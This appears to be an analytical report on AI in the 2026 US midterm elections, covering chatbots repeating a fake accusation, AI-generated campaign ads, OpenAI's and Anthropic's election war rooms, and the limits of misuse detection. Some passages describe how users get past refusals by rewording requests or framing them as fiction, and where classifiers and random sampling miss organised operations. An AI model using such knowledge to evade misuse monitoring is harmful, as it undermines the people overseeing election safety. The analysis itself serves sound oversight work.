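Chatbots can also repeat old false claims. CASM Technology, a research company, found that chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about one in six, according to Drozdiak. CASM concluded that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots. Brandt was less sure about the Talarico case and thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident. The distinction matters little to the companies because the remedy is much the same either way.

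Google and Microsoft had enough information to avoid this mistake. When Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October, it found no report of the accusation from an established outlet. A chatbot could have told users this, which would have been a useful warning about so serious a charge two weeks before an election. AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter, so checking that each cited page supported the sentence would have caught the error. Such caution would sometimes delay a true story by a few hours. But "no established news organization has reported this" is accurate whether or not the accusation is true, and users can still keep looking.

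The prompt asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. By then a fake person had, so answering "yes" without explaining that the accuser was fake would have misled a voter, even though the answer was literally true. Microsoft had warned in September that election information could be "incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". Neither Microsoft nor Google responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.

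All three tools belonged to Google or Microsoft, so the teams at OpenAI and Anthropic could not have corrected them. But those teams could have put the same question to ChatGPT and Claude as soon as the rumour began to spread. A company can stop its own chatbot from repeating a fake even if it didn't make the fake and doesn't know who did.

### AI in campaign advertising

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of Senate Republicans, made a deepfake about Talarico before Russia did. In March, it released a video of nearly a minute and a half in which an AI-generated Talarico narrated what the committee called his "extreme statements". The statements came from his old tweets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Daniel Dale of CNN quoted an assessment that called the fake "hyper-realistic"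 apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. None of the committee's earlier ads had shown a fake candidate speaking so realistically for so long. The video had an "AI generated" label, but Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* described the label as "all but invisible". PolitiFact later examined AI ads that a conservative nonprofit ran against Talarico in June.

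Such ads had become common by the end of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October the count had reached 220, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), published in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections. The project's figure for spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle was $50,000. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a new total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

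Advertisers spent these amounts on promoting the ads, not on AI. An ad with one AI-enhanced shot can therefore add its whole advertising budget to the total, even if nothing in it is deceptive. But the project called its October estimate "almost certainly" low because AI is hard to detect. The multiple of 3,000 is the least informative number because the 2024 total was so small that one additional expensive ad would have changed it greatly. The growth between September and November is much better evidence of a real shift.

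Republican campaigns and allied political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, accounted for more than 80 percent of the AI-generated ads in October, according to the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Deck put the share at 90 percent after the vote. The ads often showed an opponent beside a polarizing Democrat. In one, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walked with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and reminded him, "don't say affordable". Hochul never said it, and the ad had no AI disclaimer, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* (2026).

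Ads also targeted Republicans. One described by Xinhua showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton over the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Another put James Fishback, who ran in Florida's Republican primary for governor, at a party with Iranian leaders. Few viewers would mistake the Fishback ad for news footage, but the Hochul ad is more troubling because politicians do walk together and talk about their message.

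Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, which would be more than 150 of 220 ads. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed a patchwork of state laws for the many ads without disclosures.

Most of this was probably legal. The First Amendment gives especially strong protection to political speech, including exaggeration, satire and many false statements, and Congress had not passed a general ban on deepfakes of candidates. State laws vary in what they cover and when they apply. Texas makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate. The Republican committee's video came out in March, nearly eight months before the general election, while the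 Russian one appeared two weeks before it. A candidate who objects to an ad can also sue or threaten to. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for the House in Wisconsin, sent her opponent, Derrick Van Orden, a cease-and-desist letter over his AI ads about her.

An AI company's rules can prohibit ads that the government could not punish. An attack ad meant for a whole state seems to fall under OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, even if everything in it is true. The Hochul ad, which did not disclose its use of AI, might also break OpenAI's rule against deceiving people about the origin of AI content.

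Anthropic's rules would allow Claude to write an honest attack on Hochul's record, but inventing a quote from her and presenting it as real would probably count as deceptive campaigning. The March ad is a less clear case because its script came from Talarico's own tweets, and helping to choose and arrange them might have been acceptable. Any deception lay in making him appear to say them on camera, which Claude could not have done.

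These rules are hard to enforce against professional advertisers. A consultant can write the script in one product, generate each shot in another and add the voice in a third, and none of those companies sees the finished ad. The marker attached to the original file may be gone by the time the video airs on television. Even if OpenAI found out and banned the consultant, it could not withdraw the ad, and the television station might have no legal reason to stop airing it.

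Campaigns had also begun trying to influence chatbots' answers. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks what language models say about candidates and recommends ways to change it. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson of the Center for Campaign Innovation, which does similar research on the right. Publishing accurate material that chatbots are likely to cite is ordinary campaigning and doesn't break OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules. If a campaign used a chatbot to fill dozens of fake local news sites with the same material, both companies would have grounds to act.

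### Cyberattacks on election systems and campaigns

Little is known about AI-assisted cyberattacks before the vote, and the main public accounts of foreign interference include no confirmed case of one against US voting systems or a midterm campaign. Drozdiak's sources knew of no evidence that foreign actors were targeting voting infrastructure or trying to interfere with vote counts. According to Meduza's account of the classified report given to Warner and Himes, US agencies had found no proven Russian attempt to hack the election system or campaign networks.

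Those findings are reassuring, but they cover only what the agencies could see in October, and victims often discover intrusions late. Russian hackers entered the Democratic National Committee's network in 2015, and the public learned of it only in June 2016. The report also did not rule out attempts that the agencies suspected but could not prove.

AI's role in an attack is even harder to establish. A campaign worker who receives a polished email asking for her password cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Investigators may later find the stolen password and the server that received it without learning how the hacker prepared the email. If the hacker used ChatGPT or Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic may have the only record of it.

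## How the two war rooms worked, 28 October to the count

OpenAI's war room became public on 28 October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had set up an Election Operations Center. Election Day was six days away, and Texans had been voting early for more than a week. NBC News interviewed Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, for a segment titled "Inside OpenAI's election war room", and Steven Lee Myers covered the AI companies' war rooms for the New York Times on Election Day. Most public information about the rooms comes from these three news organizations and outlets that repeated their reporting.

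### OpenAI's centre in San Francisco

More than a dozen OpenAI employees worked in shifts around the clock at the centre in San Francisco. If the roster had fifteen people on eight-hour shifts, about five would have been there at any time. Facebook had about 20 people in its room in 2018, and they could call on thousands of others. OpenAI's centre probably worked similarly on a smaller scale, with a few people sorting urgent problems and bringing in colleagues to solve them.

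Lawson told Politico that the company was "bringing our teams together to respond quickly to emerging issues" and to enforce its policies during the voting, WPXI reported. He told NBC that the centre would help people find reliable information on when, where and how to vote, and would also combat misuse. Parks mentioned only rule-breaking users and rogue models. Lawson's description was broader because his first aim would also cover ordinary mistakes, such as giving last year's polling place.

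Politico illustrated OpenAI's cartoonification policy with a request for a photo of long voting lines. A realistic image of a three-hour queue might persuade someone to stay at home, even though it accuses nobody of fraud. OpenAI's staff could check a suspicious photo on X for the company's provenance markers, but real queues also form on Election Day, and staff would need someone at the polling place to tell them whether the one in the photo existed.

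OpenAI planned to run the centre until officials had counted every vote, which usually takes weeks in California. The plan covered the days after the election, when false stories about fraud can do the most damage because close races remain undecided and the totals keep changing.

### Anthropic's analysts in three cities

陈 reported that Anthropic's war room was also the company's first. Its purpose was to monitor abuse of the company's own products, and its analysts were spread across San Francisco, New York and Washington. Public accounts of it are less detailed than those of OpenAI's centre and leave its size and working hours unclear.

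Having staff in three cities helps on Election Day. Polls in New York open at 6 a.m., when it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco, so an analyst on the East Coast can handle the first problems at a normal hour, and colleagues in California can follow the count late into the night. But Facebook's old argument that people decide faster face to face applies less when the staff are spread out. An analyst in New York who needs an engineer in San Francisco still has to call or send a message, so any gain in speed comes mostly from agreeing in advance who will answer.

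Anthropic's October study of Claude use gives some idea of the workload the company could expect. About 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01 percent, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the rules appeared in about 0.002 percent, or roughly one for every 250 election conversations. Anthropic expected the political and election shares to rise as the vote approached.

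### Google and Meta

Coverage of new war rooms centred on OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had opened the original war room at Facebook, and for the 2024 European Parliament elections it planned an "Elections Operations Center", nearly the same name as OpenAI's. By 2026 it had ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed some other rules, so a similar team could have acted on fewer false posts. Two weeks before the vote, Newton reported that Joel Kaplan, the executive who had announced those changes, was leaving the company.

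Google had its own plan for the midterms, which Bernard compared in June with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its permanent investigators have for years published bulletins about the influence operations they remove from YouTube and other Google services. For this work, a standing team matters more than a war room in the final week.

Google and Meta had another advantage over the two AI companies because they own both AI tools and places where people see the results. If someone made a fake picture of ballot fraud with Meta AI and posted it on Facebook, Meta could in principle connect the original request to the post, count its views and remove it. OpenAI would usually have only the request and the picture. It is unclear whether Meta or Google connected their records this way during the midterms. Even though Google owned both the AI tool and the search page, its search summaries repeated the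 Russian accusation against James Talarico.

### The path of an alert

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks at noon on Election Day for thirty text messages falsely warning voters in Milwaukee that a gas leak has closed their polling places. This would be attempted demobilization, which OpenAI's rules prohibit.

ChatGPT might refuse, but the user could reword the request or describe it as dialogue for a film, so OpenAI needs to notice the attempt as well as block it. The company confirms that it monitors for violations and that its detection systems have improved since 2024. It has not published the score that triggers an alert or how long an alert takes to reach a person. An alert could also come from outside the company, for example when a voter forwards one of the texts to a local reporter, who then calls OpenAI. Facebook's team in 2018 watched the news and rival networks for such signs, but OpenAI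 has not described doing the same.

OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security, and Integrity teams then investigate, looking for patterns of misuse and attempts at covert influence. In the Milwaukee case, an investigator would want to know whether the account or related accounts had asked for similar messages about other cities, because one angry person calls for a different response from fifty accounts working through a list of Democratic or Republican neighbourhoods.

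The Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in early October shows why the pattern matters. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that the copy "looked and felt and read authentic", in remarks that Ahmed quoted. Each pitch could have come from an ordinary freelancer, so an investigator who could see all seven reporters together had much better evidence than any one editor did.

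Someone then has to decide whether to act. In its election plan, OpenAI promises privacy safeguards and "clear review processes", but does not explain them or say whether one employee can ban an account on Election Day, whether a second person has to agree, or how quickly a wrongly banned user can appeal. In 2024, Anthropic usually gave a warning for a first violation, which is reasonable for a student who has misunderstood the rules. But a warning to the Milwaukee user at 12.30 would mostly prompt them to open another account.

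OpenAI can restrict or ban an account, but it cannot recall texts that have already been sent. If the messages went out at 12:15, a ban at 1:00 does not help voters in Milwaukee.

They would benefit more from a warning to the city's election office, which could announce that every polling place was open. Such warnings are the least documented step. OpenAI's public reports on misuse come out too slowly to help with a lie that matters only until the polls close. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and other companies when it sees fit, but has published no rule for when it must. OpenAI's plan describes contacts with the national associations of state election officials, mainly to brief them on cyber defence. It gives no number for a city clerk to call, although Senator Mark Warner had asked AI companies in March for rapid-response channels that journalists and civil society groups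 could use.

Warning the federal government was also difficult for a company. DiMolfetta had reported in mid-October that cooperation between federal agencies and their partners in the states and industry was weakening. The cuts to election defences therefore affected the delivery of an alert as well as the tips that might prompt one. OpenAI could still call Wisconsin's officials directly, but it would have needed to know the right person beforehand.

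### Why people have to check the alarms

Very few alerts would be as clear as the one from Milwaukee. If a million conversations contained 20 violations, a classifier that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other conversations would raise 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If the company banned every flagged account, it would punish more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

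The assumed error rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. Only about 5,100 conversations in a million concerned elections in October. If all 1,000 false alarms came from those, the classifier would wrongly flag about one election conversation in five. A better classifier might wrongly flag only 1 percent of them and no conversations on other subjects. But election talk then grew roughly tenfold. Anthropic found that on Election Day, more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. The table shows the alarms in a million conversations if the number of violations stays at 20.

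| Assumed errors by the classifier | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations | 18 | about 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of election conversations, at October's level | 18 | about 51 | 26% |
| Wrongly flags 1% of election conversations, at Election Day's level | 18 | about 500 | 3.5% |

The better classifier makes the October workload manageable, but nearly three in four alarms are still false. On Election Day its false alarms increase tenfold, when staff have the least time to read them. Violations might also become more common that day, which would raise both the share of alarms that are true and the total workload.

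The starting figure is uncertain too. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, 0.002 percent is only about five, a count that could easily occur by chance if the true rate were anywhere from about 6 to 47 per million. Even at 47 per million, the first classifier in the table would flag 42 violations along with roughly 1,000 false alarms, so checking would be needed anywhere in that range.

Reading 1,018 flagged conversations at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, which five people could finish in an afternoon and evening. But those flags come from only one million conversations. For a hundred million, the same classifier would produce more than 3,000 hours of reading, too much for a war room of a dozen or so people. Permanent reviewers, and probably further automated checks, have to remove most of the false alarms first, leaving the war room with the few cases that are urgent or hard to judge.

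Counting alarms by account also helps. At the 0.1 percent error rate, an innocent person with twenty conversations has about a 2 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off two or more. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated, but a teacher preparing a week of lessons on voter suppression could set off an alarm every day, and a reviewer would need to notice that she was a teacher.

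### Useful work or publicity

The best argument for a war room is that delay does more harm on Election Day than at other times. A false message that a polling place has closed is useful to its sender for only a few hours, so a review that ends the next morning comes too late. Lawson defended the centre on the grounds that it could respond quickly. He had an interest in presenting it well, but his reasoning is sound and fits what happened in Brazil in 2018, when Facebook's team removed a false election date in under an hour.

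Most outside praise was for work the companies did apart from their war rooms. Ahmed called it "encouraging" that a technology company had caught the Iranian operation, and Newton's newsletter ran a headline on 27 October about OpenAI's "clever policy to fight deepfakes". OpenAI stopped the Iranian operatives several weeks before it announced its war room, which suggests that its permanent investigators could do difficult work without one.

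Ahmed also warned that significant flaws remained in AI safeguards, including most chatbots' failure to recognize AI-generated material. Fixing that would take time, he wrote, so a war room that opened in the last week could do little about it.

Newton asked on election night whether the old playbook was working, without calling the rooms a stunt. Angelo Carusone and Molly McKew had more directly questioned whether Facebook's 2018 room was for publicity. Their doubts also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, since outsiders again had to rely largely on what the companies told reporters.

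The timing gives the objection some support. DiMolfetta reported on 20 October that senior Democrats were pressing AI developers and social media companies for stronger safeguards. OpenAI updated its election plan that day without mentioning the centre, then publicized the centre eight days later. Anthropic had its own reason to care about its reputation, because it had just filed to go public. AI was also unpopular. In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

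Most of OpenAI's work was probably genuine, and none of this shows that it was for display, though the company probably also saw a benefit in publicizing it. OpenAI had brought together its safety, investigation, legal and policy teams for the 2024 election without publicizing a war room, and it would have needed similar staff on duty in 2026 whether or not Politico wrote about them. The announcement may also have had some practical use, if it reminded an election official to contact OpenAI or deterred a casual troublemaker.

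### Political money tied to the companies

While these teams watched for election abuse, their companies had ties to super PACs that were spending heavily on the same elections. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

Anthropic, as a company, gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Fighting Their War Through Super PACs* (2026). OpenAI's connection was through its president, Greg Brockman, who helped found the rival group Leading the Future. *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reported that Brockman personally gave the group $50 million and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave another $50 million.

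Press accounts often blurred this difference. Intelligibberish called Leading the Future "backed by OpenAI", although the backers it named were Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report, more carefully referred to super PACs tied to OpenAI's investors. Brockman gave his own money, so it did not commit OpenAI to a candidate the way Anthropic's donation associated the company with Public First's choices.

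The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who supported AI regulation, and an early ad against him attacked laws such as New York's RAISE Act as part of a "chaotic patchwork". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Public First Action and other groups that favoured regulation spent $19 million for Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Micah Lasher beat him in June with 39 percent of the vote and told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

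Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending was partly a signal to other politicians. One side wanted them to expect attacks if they regulated AI without the industry's input, and the other wanted them to expect support. Intelligibberish noted that the ads were often about immigration, healthcare or Trump instead of AI. By late October the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

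No named critic appears to have accused either war room of a conflict of interest. Kovacevich discussed the money as a contest over regulation, four months before the rooms opened. But a conflict could easily arise. Suppose Anthropic's analysts discovered that a consultant for a candidate supported by Public First was using Claude to invent testimonials from voters. Banning the consultant would hurt a candidate whom their employer's money was helping. If they let the case wait until Wednesday, the candidate's opponent would have good reason to suspect a favour.

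OpenAI's staff could face a similar problem with Leading the Future itself. If one of the group's contractors used ChatGPT to write thousands of mailers against a candidate, the contractor would break OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, even if every statement in the mailers was true. The staff would then have to enforce the ban against a group that OpenAI's president had founded and funded. OpenAI's election plan has no special procedure for this, such as sending the case to an outside reviewer.

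## Election Day and the reviews that followed

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. AI had been an issue in the campaign. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races, and that super PACs that supported the AI industry had struggled to turn their spending into victories. There is much less evidence that anyone used AI to disrupt the voting.

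### What went wrong during the vote

A bomb threat at a polling place in Ohio briefly forced people to vote outdoors, and equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote. DiMolfetta (2026) reported these events in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*. The article came out shortly after 5 p.m. Eastern time on Election Day, while most polls were still open, so it doesn't cover the evening or the count.

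None of these incidents required AI. Anyone can phone in a bomb threat, and a voter who sees a broken machine can post a real photo of it with a false explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic could not have prevented these incidents by refusing a request or banning an account. Election officials dealt with the Ohio threat by moving the voting outside, and the best answer to the fraud claims was a quick explanation from the people who ran the machines.

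The companies' chatbots could still have made the rumours worse. Anyone who asked one that afternoon why the machines in Florida had failed was asking about a claim only hours old. Two weeks earlier, when the Talarico video appeared, two chatbots and Google's search summaries had mishandled a similarly new claim. Asking every major chatbot about the machines once an hour would have shown whether they did better this time, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

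Much of the pressure on the election in its last days came from legal disputes. On the morning of Election Day, the commentary site America 2.0 rated the danger to the vote "elevated" in its running tracker of risks. It listed a Supreme Court decision that let California count 20,000 disputed ballots, and rulings that stopped the Justice Department from demanding ballots from the state. It also noted that no one had shown that any vote had been altered, that nearly every ballot had a paper record and that every state audits its results. Paper records and audits protect the count better than a chatbot company's rules do, but they don't help a voter who stayed home because of a fake message.

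Three weeks later, Open Measures' *After the Vote* found that the results had heightened tensions within political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. Open Measures tracks harmful content online, so it was well placed to notice calls for unrest. Its finding makes a large hoax that brought people onto the streets unlikely, but it does not rule out a scheme that quietly persuaded a few thousand people not to vote, since that would not have caused unrest.

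The best-documented AI fakes of the campaign had therefore appeared before Election Day. Given the early report of limited threats, officials had probably not noticed a major cyberattack by then, but intrusions are often discovered months later.

### OpenAI's missing account

OpenAI reported on its 2024 election work three days after that vote. By early December 2026, a month after the midterms, it did not appear to have published any account of what its Election Operations Center had found.

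OpenAI has the material for a review. In 2024 it counted how many requests for pictures of leading politicians ChatGPT rejected in the last month of the campaign. A similar count for 2026 could show how many requests for election images produced a drawing, and how many users then reworded the request until they got a photorealistic picture. OpenAI could also report how many alerts reached the centre, how many were real and how long staff took to act on them.

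OpenAI already has a good format for reporting any organized campaign that the centre discovered. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Investigators started with AI-generated social media posts, which led them to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia, and attempts to hide that the operators were Russian. The report covers in turn who was responsible, what they did with AI, what they did without it and what effect they had. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached fairly small audiences.

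The part on activity without AI is especially useful because it shows that the investigators looked beyond their own records. If OpenAI had found only the posts, it would have seen a few accounts writing about foreign policy. An election report with the same four parts would let readers judge whether the centre had stopped a serious operation or a few pranks.

A delay could have several innocent reasons. An investigation of this kind can take months, the count went on for weeks after the vote, and publishing details of how staff caught someone can help the next operator avoid detection. OpenAI may also have told officials more than it has told the public. But it is equally possible that the centre found very little, and outsiders cannot know which explanation is right until the company publishes something.

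### How people used Claude

Anthropic's October study of 250,000 conversations used Anthropic Insights, a tool that groups similar conversations so that researchers can study patterns while protecting users' privacy. If the study's percentages apply to the whole sample, about 14,400 conversations touched on politics and 1,275 concerned elections or voting. In about 25, someone asked whom or what to vote for, and in about five, someone made a request that broke Anthropic's election rules.

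The "politics" category was broad. It included following the news, researching public policy and navigating government services, so even a question about renewing a permit might count. The narrower election category is a better guide to what a war room would have to handle.

In its December review, Anthropic reported that about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day, up from 5.75 percent in the October week. Conversations about elections and voting rose from 0.51 percent of the total to more than 5 percent, while other political conversations went from about 5.2 percent to no more than about 5 percent. Almost all of the increase therefore came from people asking about the election, assuming that Anthropic defined both categories the same way each time.

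More people used Claude during the midterms than during any earlier US election, so any fault in its answers could reach more voters than before. The comparison covers few elections because Anthropic first released Claude in 2023.

Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh the options or choose for them in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests. A voter who knows nothing about two Senate candidates can still go by their parties, but many judicial candidates run without a party label, and a ballot measure may be a paragraph of legal language about bonds. These contests also have the fewest news articles for a chatbot to draw on, so Claude's advice about them was probably the hardest to check.

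*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis, also found that users sought information more than recommendations, and sought more of it near elections. Because it used data from Anthropic's Economic Index, its agreement with Anthropic's findings helps check the company's interpretation of the data but not how the company collected it. The analysis begins with a July New York Times report about people who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out.

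That report can be consistent with a rate of 0.01 percent because the rate is a share of all conversations, including those about computer code and dinner recipes. Among election conversations in October, about one in 50 asked the chatbot to choose. Information and advice are also hard to separate. A voter who asks which of two judges gives longer sentences is asking a factual question, but the answer may decide her vote.

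Neither study shows how many people had these conversations. One enthusiast might account for thirty of them, and Claude's users are not typical of American voters. Describing how voters in general used chatbots would require similar figures from OpenAI and Google.

### What five conversations can show

The December review concluded that Anthropic's safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources and that misuse had remained rare. The reliability of the second conclusion depends on how well Anthropic can count misuse, and the October study shows that this is hard to do.

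With only about five violations in the sample, even a large change in the rate would be difficult to detect. If a second sample of the same size, taken on Election Day, had contained ten violations, the increase could have been due to chance. Even if the true rate had not changed, two samples with fifteen violations between them would split at least that unevenly about 30 percent of the time. To measure the rate to within about 20 percent either way, Anthropic would need roughly 100 violations, from a sample of about five million conversations.

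Sorting errors also matter more in such a small category. Clio, the tool Anthropic used for its 2024 election figures, recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy in a test on synthetic conversations. That is accurate enough to show that election talk grew tenfold, but it gives little assurance about a category of five conversations, where two sorting errors would change the result by 40 percent.

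A random sample is also a poor way to find an organized operation. If Claude.ai handled 100 million conversations in the week of the study (a hypothetical figure), the sample included one in 400. An operator who held 200 conversations would have had about a 40 percent chance of appearing in the sample, usually through a single chat that looked harmless by itself.

The percentages also describe only Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app. Anyone running hundreds of fake accounts would have good reason to use the developer interface instead, since a program can send requests through it automatically. When outside researchers tried Anthropic Insights in the spring of 2026, Anthropic left out data from business customers and from developers who used that interface. Anthropic may have good contractual reasons for this, but it excludes the users best equipped to produce propaganda in bulk.

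Violations in 2026 are also hard to compare with those in earlier elections because Anthropic's rules had changed. Most of the violations Anthropic found in 2024 concerned political campaigning, which it no longer banned outright by 2026. A volunteer who asked Claude for an honest leaflet about a school board candidate would have broken the rules in 2024 but not in 2026. A drop in violations could therefore be due to the looser rules alone.

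The count doesn't measure harm, because it includes attempts that Claude refused and leaves out Claude's own mistakes about deadlines and polling places.

### Why a quiet election proves little

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the companies' war rooms worked, because a disaster was unlikely even without them.

A rough calculation shows how little a quiet day should change anyone's mind about the war rooms. Suppose someone believed before the vote that there was a 50 percent chance the rooms could stop most serious abuse, and that a quiet Election Day was 95 percent likely if they could and 80 percent likely if they could not. After a quiet day, that person should raise the estimate only to about 54 percent. A damaging hoax made with ChatGPT would have justified lowering it to 20 percent.

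These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to set the second one high, because AI did little damage in the 2024 election, when neither company had announced a war room. Anyone who credits the war rooms for the calm in 2026 has to explain why 2024 was calm too.

Anthropic's own conclusion makes it even harder to argue that its war room prevented harm, because if misuse was rare, its analysts had little to stop. A rare event can still be serious, and a company may be right to keep people on duty for an emergency that never comes, but that doesn't show that the war room prevented anything.

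One possible explanation is that few people tried to misuse these products. The low rate of violations supports this, as does the poor record of earlier influence operations, most of which used AI to make posts that hardly anybody read. An operator might reasonably decide that making more was not worth the trouble. But Russia, China and Iran had all used AI against American audiences by October, so this explanation is more plausible for ChatGPT and Claude during the last week than for the campaign as a whole.

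Another possibility is that people who wanted to deceive voters used other tools. This is quite likely for images and video, because Claude makes neither and other generators were less strict than ChatGPT about scenes of ballot fraud. If so, the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic might have worked as intended without protecting voters.

The abuse might also have gone undetected, given the federal cuts and weaker cooperation that DiMolfetta described in October. If fewer officials look for foreign operations and fewer share what they find, fewer incidents will become public even if operators are just as active. A given number of reported incidents is therefore less reassuring in 2026 than it would have been in 2024.

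### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes different predictions, though not about the figure that companies most often publish.

| Evidence | The rooms stopped abuse | Few people tried | Abuse used other tools | Abuse went unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected on ChatGPT and Claude | Many | Few | Few | Few |
| Harmful AI content found by outsiders | Little | Little | Plenty, from other products | Little at first, more from ChatGPT and Claude later |
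| Planted test operations | Staff catch most | No prediction | No prediction | Staff miss most |

A low count of detected attempts fits three of the four explanations. It can weaken the fourth, that the war rooms stopped a large amount of abuse, but it cannot show which of the other three is correct. The other two kinds of evidence would require more cooperation.

Researchers could collect the election fakes and fake accounts found during the campaign and ask every large AI company to check them against its records. A match would show which product the operators had used. The results could also show whether most of the fakes came from other companies' generators or from models that people run on their own computers, rather than from OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Each company could report how many of its matches it had already found itself, which would give a rough detection rate.

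Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose OpenAI had found 20 operations on its own, outsiders had found ten that used ChatGPT, and four were on both lists. OpenAI would have found four of the outsiders' ten, or 40 percent. If that rate held for all operations, the 20 it found would be 40 percent of about 50. The two lists together contain 26, so both searches would have missed about 24. The method assumes that the searches are independent, but both would tend to catch the clumsiest operators, so the true number of missed operations would probably be higher.

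A company could measure detection more directly by planting operations of its own. Testers would open ordinary accounts, behave as a foreign operator might and record how long it took anyone to notice. Anthropic's simulated conversations test whether Claude refuses a harmful request, while a planted operation would also test the classifiers, the reviewers and the investigators who connect accounts. The test could run the week before Election Day to avoid distracting staff on the day itself.

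Even a good result would not show how much the war room itself had contributed. In April, Anthropic described its classifiers and threat intelligence team as an "always-on first line of defense", and they would have been working on 3 November with or without a special team. The most useful figure would be the time between an alert and a decision. For example, if the typical delay for urgent cases had fallen from six hours in September to forty minutes in the last week, with a similar mix of cases, that would be good evidence that the war room had sped up decisions as intended. Both companies probably have the timestamps, but neither appears to have published them.

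Outsiders would trust such figures more if they could produce some of them themselves. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes an arrangement that could be adapted for this. Three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR, chose their own questions and used Anthropic Insights to analyse roughly 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to withhold anything that might help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It also released the combined data from each project.

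The exception for information that might help rule-breakers could seriously hinder a study of election misuse, because describing what the classifiers missed would also show people how to evade them. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by publishing the number of missed violations without the details. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no violations, since the October rate implies one in every 50,000. Researchers would do better to read conversations that a classifier had scored just below the alert threshold, where missed violations are likely to be most common, along with a smaller random sample of the rest.
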